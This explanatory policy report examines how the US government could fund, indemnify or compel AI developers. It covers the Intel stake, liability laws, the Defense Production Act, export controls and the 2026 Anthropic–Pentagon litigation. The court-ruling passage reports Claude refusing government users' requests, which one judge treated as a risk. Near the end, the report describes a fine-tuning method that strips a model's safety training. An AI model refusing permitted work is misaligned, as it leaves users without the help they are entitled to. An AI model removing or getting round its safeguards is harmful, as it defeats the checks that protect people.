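In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, at $20.47 a share. It paid the $8.9 billion with grants that Intel had been due to receive under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a related programme to make secure chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received warrants for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories.

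By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios, in a year when chip stocks generally rose. On paper, the government's stake had gained more than $30 billion. Without the deal, taxpayers would have given Intel the same money as grants and received no shares in return.

The Intel deal is a poor precedent for OpenAI's offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* notes that the government was able to pay for the Intel shares with money left over from an existing law. No such law covers AI developers. Intel also needed cash, whereas OpenAI was offering its shares for nothing, which would raise no money for data centres.

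Operation Warp Speed relied on advance purchases of Covid-19 vaccines instead. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Pfizer paid for its own development and won authorisation in less than five months. Moderna received a purchase contract and nearly $1 billion towards development. The government also backed two vaccines that American regulators never authorised, one from AstraZeneca and one from Sanofi and GSK.

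The government expected some vaccines to fail, so it backed several built on different technologies. It could trust the results because each company had to run large trials, which an experienced regulator judged. An AI contract could copy the payment terms. For example, an agency might promise to buy $2 billion of computer-security work from any developer whose model found and repaired an agreed number of weaknesses in a hidden test. It could not safely write the same kind of contract for "AGI", because there is no comparable regulator to judge whether a system qualifies.

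### Indemnification and limits on liability

Officials can also protect a developer from the cost of harming other people. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the head of a defence agency promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", much as the government covered DuPont's during the Second World War. The contract must define the risk, and the government pays only what insurance does not. It owes nothing if the company's senior managers caused the harm through wilful misconduct or bad faith.

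Agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not provided, but Public Law 85-804 makes an exception for indemnities of this kind. An official who could not find $6 billion for a guarantee might therefore still be able to sign an indemnity with no upper limit. The indemnity has to assist national defence and concern work under the contract. It might cover a model that controls dangerous chemistry experiments for the Pentagon, but not the same company's consumer chatbot.

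The contractor defence can defeat an injured person's claim altogether. An indemnity leaves the claim in place and makes taxpayers pay it.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for accidents at nuclear power stations. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, far below the cap. No accident covered by the law has been large enough to show whether Congress would pay the rest.

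The PREP Act of 2005 protects makers of emergency medical products, such as vaccines, from almost all lawsuits over injuries. During a declared public-health emergency, injured people can sue only for wilful misconduct and must otherwise apply to a federal compensation programme. Companies supplied Covid-19 vaccines quickly under this protection, but the programme worked badly for claimants. By June 2024 it had decided only about a quarter of the more than 13,000 claims it had received, and had rejected nearly all of those.

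Suppose an AI system causes $40 billion of damage and its developer has $1 billion of insurance. With a full indemnity, taxpayers pay $39 billion. With a shared fund like the nuclear industry's, AI companies and their insurers pay $16 billion and the victims lose $24 billion unless Congress helps them. With immunity like a vaccine maker's, the victims depend entirely on the compensation programme.

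Of these, the shared fund would do the most for safety, because each developer would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' precautions. But the nuclear operators whose liability Congress capped need a licence, and vaccine makers need a regulator's authorisation to sell, while AI developers need neither. Giving them the same protection now would remove some of the pressure from lawsuits without a regulator's judgement to replace it.

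### What the successful deals had in common

Lockheed, Chrysler and Pfizer all sold kinds of products that people already knew how to make and test. Their backers also stood to lose money if things went wrong. Lockheed's banks had lent it hundreds of millions of dollars without a guarantee, Chrysler's workers and lenders had made concessions, and Pfizer had paid for its own research. In the Lockheed and Chrysler loan deals, the government had a strong claim on the company's assets, but at Solyndra it gave up part of its claim.

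These similarities are only suggestive, because people remember the cases that caused the most argument. A rescued company can also repay loans it didn't need. Lockheed's factories might have kept making aircraft under new owners after a bankruptcy, and nobody can observe what Chrysler's workers and lenders would have done without a rescue. Intel's result might look quite different if measured after a fall in chip stocks.

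Judging the whole programme is fairer than judging one loan. The Energy Department's loan programmes, which had backed Solyndra, had lost about $780 million by late 2014 and collected about $810 million in interest, so they roughly broke even before counting the Treasury's borrowing costs. Tesla, another borrower, received a $465 million loan in 2010 and repaid it in 2013, nine years early. The department had warrants for about three million Tesla shares, but early repayment cancelled them under the terms of the loan. Taxpayers bore the loss on Solyndra and missed most of the gain on Tesla. A government that wanted gains from successful companies to cover its losses on failed ones would need warrants that remained valid after early repayment.

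If the government funds only one developer, such as the company that made the boldest announcement, it can't offset a loss on that company with gains from others.

### Moral hazard and the cost of keeping out spies

Moral hazard is the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has a 30% chance of being worth $25 billion and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. It returns $7.5 billion on average, so it isn't worth building. But if the developer puts in $1 billion and borrows $9 billion under a federal guarantee, it has a 30% chance of keeping $16 billion after repaying the loan, which is worth $4.8 billion on average. The developer therefore gains $3.8 billion on average, the government loses $6.3 billion, and the country is $2.5 billion worse off. Without the guarantee, nobody would make the loan, because even the whole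 $25 billion would be too little to compensate lenders for a 70% chance of losing their money.

Warren describes the same process on a larger scale in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). She argues that companies take on so much debt that their failure would damage the economy, and then demand a rescue. They can borrow this much without a written guarantee if lenders believe the government would have to help. A public stake might strengthen that belief. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion, with which the government would have $60 billion to lose.

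Supporters of public money reply that investors will not pay for everything the country needs from a developer, and their best example is protection against foreign intelligence services. Suppose theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $10 billion in lost business and cost the country $50 billion in total, and that spending $3 billion on better security would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. The developer would save only $2 billion on average, so its shareholders would rather take the risk, even though the country would save $10 billion.

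This reply justifies paying for security but not guaranteeing a data centre, which investors will finance themselves if they expect it to make money. In the example, the government needs to contribute only a little more than $1 billion, because it is in the developer's own interest to buy the first $2 billion of protection.

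## How far a government can compel the company

A developer that turns down public money avoids the conditions attached to it. Officials who still want its model, or want to restrict what it does, need a law that lets them act without its consent. American law gives them strong powers over products a company already sells, over information and over exports, but much less power to make a company build something it does not want to. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, then punished it instead, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether the punishment was lawful.

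### The Defense Production Act

The government's most obvious source of power over the company is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I also lets officials ration scarce goods, and another section of the act lets them demand information from industry. The act also authorizes funding for factories and protects some agreements between competitors.

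| Power | What it can make a developer do | What it probably cannot make it do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Accept an order for a service it already sells, and serve the government before other customers | Train a new model, or remove the safeguards from an existing one |
| Allocation | Set aside computing capacity for defence work | Give up control of its ordinary sales, unless the president finds a critical shortage |
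| Industry survey | Report on its training runs, chips, security and test results | Change how it trains or releases a model |

The Pentagon places about 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. Anyone who wilfully refuses a valid order risks up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, and a court can force the company to comply. The law also protects the company from claims by customers whose orders it delays to fill a priority order.

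If the Pentagon ordered a developer's standard model for a missile-warning centre, the developer would probably have to supply it, even if its servers were full and other customers had to wait. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. A developer whose usual terms ban use in autonomous weapons could rely on both rules to reject an order that required it to drop the ban. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that the model is the same product with or without the ban, since changing the contract takes no engineering.

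An order to retrain the model is harder to defend, because it would make engineers create a new product, whereas a priority order normally puts the government ahead of other customers for an existing one. The closest precedent supporting the government is from March 2020, when President Trump told officials to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them and did not challenge the order, so the episode is weak evidence that the government could compel an unwilling company.

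*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a developer might also argue that the Act does not cover software at all, and compares such a case with Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple argued in 2016 that an order to write new code would violate its freedom of speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question. The Act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information, which helps the government argue that the Act covers software.

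Under an allocation order, officials might reserve 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips for defending computer networks. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep masks and gloves in the country. To control a material throughout the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Officials could more easily make that finding about chips than about a model, because a company with enough chips to run a model can copy it for any number of users.

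President Biden used the survey power on AI developers in October 2023, when he invoked the DPA to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report that too. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, before the rule was final. Critics thought Biden had stretched a wartime industrial law too far. No court ruled on that objection, so another president could try to require such reports again.

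The federal government still surveys companies outside AI. Newsroom America lists a November 2026 survey in which the Pentagon and the Commerce Department will ask roughly 500 manufacturers what is holding back 3D printing for defence. A similar survey of AI developers could reveal a model that a developer uses only internally, which officials would not discover through ordinary purchasing, but it would give them no power to change the company's behaviour.

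The Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, as it has done repeatedly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September. The extension was part of a stopgap spending bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

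If the Defense Production Act lapsed again, as it did for several weeks in October and November 2025, the government would lose its priority, allocation and survey powers until Congress acted. It would keep the antitrust protection for approved agreements, one of four provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A House bill would extend the rest of the Act for five years.

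### Emergency powers

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring a national emergency gives the president only the emergency powers that Congress has written into other laws, and he has to name the ones he is using. Congress can end an emergency early, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses if the president vetoes the resolution.

More than a hundred laws contain such powers, though most have little to do with AI. One lets the president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one, in return for compensation. It might cover the cables into a data centre but not an AI model, which isn't a communications network.

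The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, if he first determines that there is an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Officials could freeze a hostile investor's shares in the developer, or stop the company from renting chips to a Chinese customer. But they could not use the law to make American engineers work for the Pentagon.

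IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that its model's answers, and perhaps its published weights, qualify.

The Supreme Court again read the law narrowly on 20 February 2026. Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most imports, and the Court ruled 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The case did not concern AI, but the same judges are unlikely to read "regulate" as including a power to make a company retrain its model.

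### Export controls as leverage

Export controls, which require no emergency or purchase, would be a better way for officials to pressure a developer. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a listed technology abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, and Congress exempted these decisions from most court review.

A government can put a lot of pressure on a company by sending it a letter. In April 2025 the US government wrote to Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to record charges of up to $5.5 billion. That August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licences.

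Export controls can also affect a developer's staff. If an engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's country. If the Commerce Department controlled the developer's training methods, some of its foreign researchers might have to stop work until their licences arrived. The Biden administration created a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

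Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who also serves on the president's AI task force, openly threatened in October 2026 to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is credible because the government would need no new law, although the Commerce Department, not Michael, would have to carry it out. A developer could still sue if officials imposed a control to punish its opinions. Export controls would also hurt an American exporter.

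### The steel mills in 1952

The Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. The president also needs legal authority to take the property. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A surviving section of the military draft law lets the president order military goods from any plant capable of making them, and take over the plant if its owner refuses. Congress wrote that section for factories, and it covers only goods meant exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme.

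In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman tried to take over the steel industry without relying on a statute. Steelworkers were about to strike because the companies would not raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. On 8 April, hours before the strike, Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, and the workers stayed on the job.

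Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under a 1947 labour law. Congress had considered including a seizure power in that law and rejected it. The DPA's requisition procedure was also still in force, but his lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. He relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that neither supported the seizure. The dissenters thought the president could protect the supply of steel in wartime until Congress decided what to do. The government returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

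Justice Robert Jackson agreed with Black but wrote separately, and later courts have relied mostly on his opinion. He divided presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done.

| What Congress has done | The president's legal position | An example with an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | Strongest | A priority order for a model that the developer already sells |
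| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain | An order to keep a model running for hospitals during a cyberattack, after its developer has decided to withdraw it |
| Forbidden it, or made clear that it does not want the president to have the power | Weakest | Seizure of the weights by executive order, ignoring the procedures in existing laws |

A government lawyer might dispute the last example, because Congress let the requisition power expire without forbidding seizure. Jackson's reasoning would still count against the seizure, because Congress has kept narrower procedures for ordering military goods and taking plants, and a president who ignored them would be acting much as Truman did. The uncertain category could be important for AI because Congress has passed so few laws on AI. Jackson expected such cases to depend more on events than on abstract theory, so a court might be more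 willing to accept a week of government control during an attack than a permanent takeover.

### The railways in 1917

A 1916 army spending act let the president take possession of transport systems in time of war. By the end of 1917, eight months after the United States had entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were jammed around the eastern ports. President Wilson used the act to take control of the railways on 28 December.

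Congress set the terms the following March. Each railway would receive its average operating income for the three years to June 1917, and the government had to return the lines within 21 months of peace. The government returned them on 1 March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion.

Railway owners therefore knew what they would be paid and when federal control would end. Truman's order specified neither for the steel companies. But the railway formula would not suit an AI developer. Past income was a reasonable guide to the value of a railway's lines, but an AI developer may have lost money for years and still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

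Britain has a faster procedure that still involves legislators. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days. A similar American law could let officials act on the first day of a crisis while requiring Congress to vote within a week.

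### Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. The Pentagon did not try to seize Anthropic's model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

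Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as part of a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

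In December, Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that officials should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic told Albergotti that this account was "patently false" and that every version of its proposed terms had allowed missile defence.

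The two sides also disagreed about what happened after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, what part the model had played. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence,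 but he never invoked the DPA.

Hegseth's formal designation of 3 March relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed cases in both California and Washington. In late March Lin blocked the government's actions while the California case continued, and the administration appealed. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the part of the designation challenged there. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could keep working for other agencies but could not join new Pentagon contracts.

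### The two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a sensitive military system. The Pentagon had suggested that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, but Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

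Lin also found that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The company lost one important claim, which cited Youngstown, because Lin held that it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using its products. Youngstown helps a company more when the government has taken its property than when the government has stopped being its customer.

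On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other half of the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. The 2018 law at issue refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and covers manipulation that would deny or disrupt the use of a system. Katsas held that the law does not require bad motives. Limits that Anthropic trained into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the argument over a military operation had left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it. He rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation.

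Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes selling to the military riskier for other technology companies. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

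The judges also differed about the facts. Katsas treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. Lin described one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem. In the Pentagon's version of Claude, the two disputed bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

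According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but no court has approved Hegseth's wider boycott.

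### Who had the better argument

The Pentagon's case is about who controls military operations, and it does not depend on Anthropic having any hostile intent. Soldiers answer to elected leaders, who answer to Congress, the courts and voters, but a supplier answers to none of them for a military operation. A commander also cannot plan around a company's interpretation of its own contract. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti.

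Based on what it knew about Claude, Anthropic argued that the model was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that a manufacturer should be free to say so. Amodei also thought surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and AI could combine scattered records about millions of Americans. An "all lawful uses" clause would allow such surveillance wherever the law failed to prohibit it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

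Both arguments support the Pentagon buying from another company, which Lin said it was free to do. Banning military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic would not have made any commander's software more dependable, so it is hard to see the ban as anything but punishment.

Lin also thought the DPA threat was inconsistent with the supply-chain label, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, but the two remedies contradict each other, because a DPA order would have kept Claude on military networks and the label removed it.

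### What compulsion cannot extract

Sawyer could run the steel mills because the managers and workers already knew how to make steel and kept making it. An AI developer's most valuable asset may be its researchers' knowledge of how to build the next model, which the government cannot seize. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so employees who object to a government order can resign.

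The government would depend less on Anthropic's staff if it only wanted the present model. Claude does not change after the Pentagon installs it, so officials who held the weights could keep running it without the company's help. They might also be able to remove the model's safeguards themselves. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Government engineers could try something similar, though removing refusals would not make the model better at choosing targets.

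A seized model would soon fall behind if nobody improved it, perhaps before the courts had decided how much the government owed the company. The government would need the company's researchers to train a successor if it wanted to stay ahead. Researchers who stayed unwillingly could follow every instruction and still contribute few ideas, and managers would struggle to tell whether an experiment had failed for lack of effort.

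The Pentagon could also lose goodwill at companies it has not threatened. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, although their employers compete with it.

Compulsion is more useful when officials can verify compliance. They can tell whether a developer has delivered a copy of its model or given the military priority on its servers, and inspectors can compare its survey answers with its records.

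### Whether a threat is enough

A government may never need to test its powers if companies give way first, and some apparently do. Developers slowed their cryptography research in 2026, although nobody has identified a law that required it. Seven other companies accepted "lawful operational use" in May, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. That may not be why they accepted, because an official had told Albergotti in February that xAI had already agreed and other developers were close.

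Anthropic did not give way, although it estimated that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had compromised on many terms during the negotiations but considered the last two restrictions part of its reason for existing. The government's lawyers later pointed out that the company's valuation had risen, but by then Lin had blocked the sanctions. A threat is therefore more likely to make a company deliver faster or accept a security inspection than to make it concede something its founders and staff regard as a matter of principle.

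Repeated threats could also reduce what the government learns. The NSA's tests of advanced models before release depend on developers' consent, and a company that expects an argument over military use to end in a boycott has a reason to withhold its strongest model.
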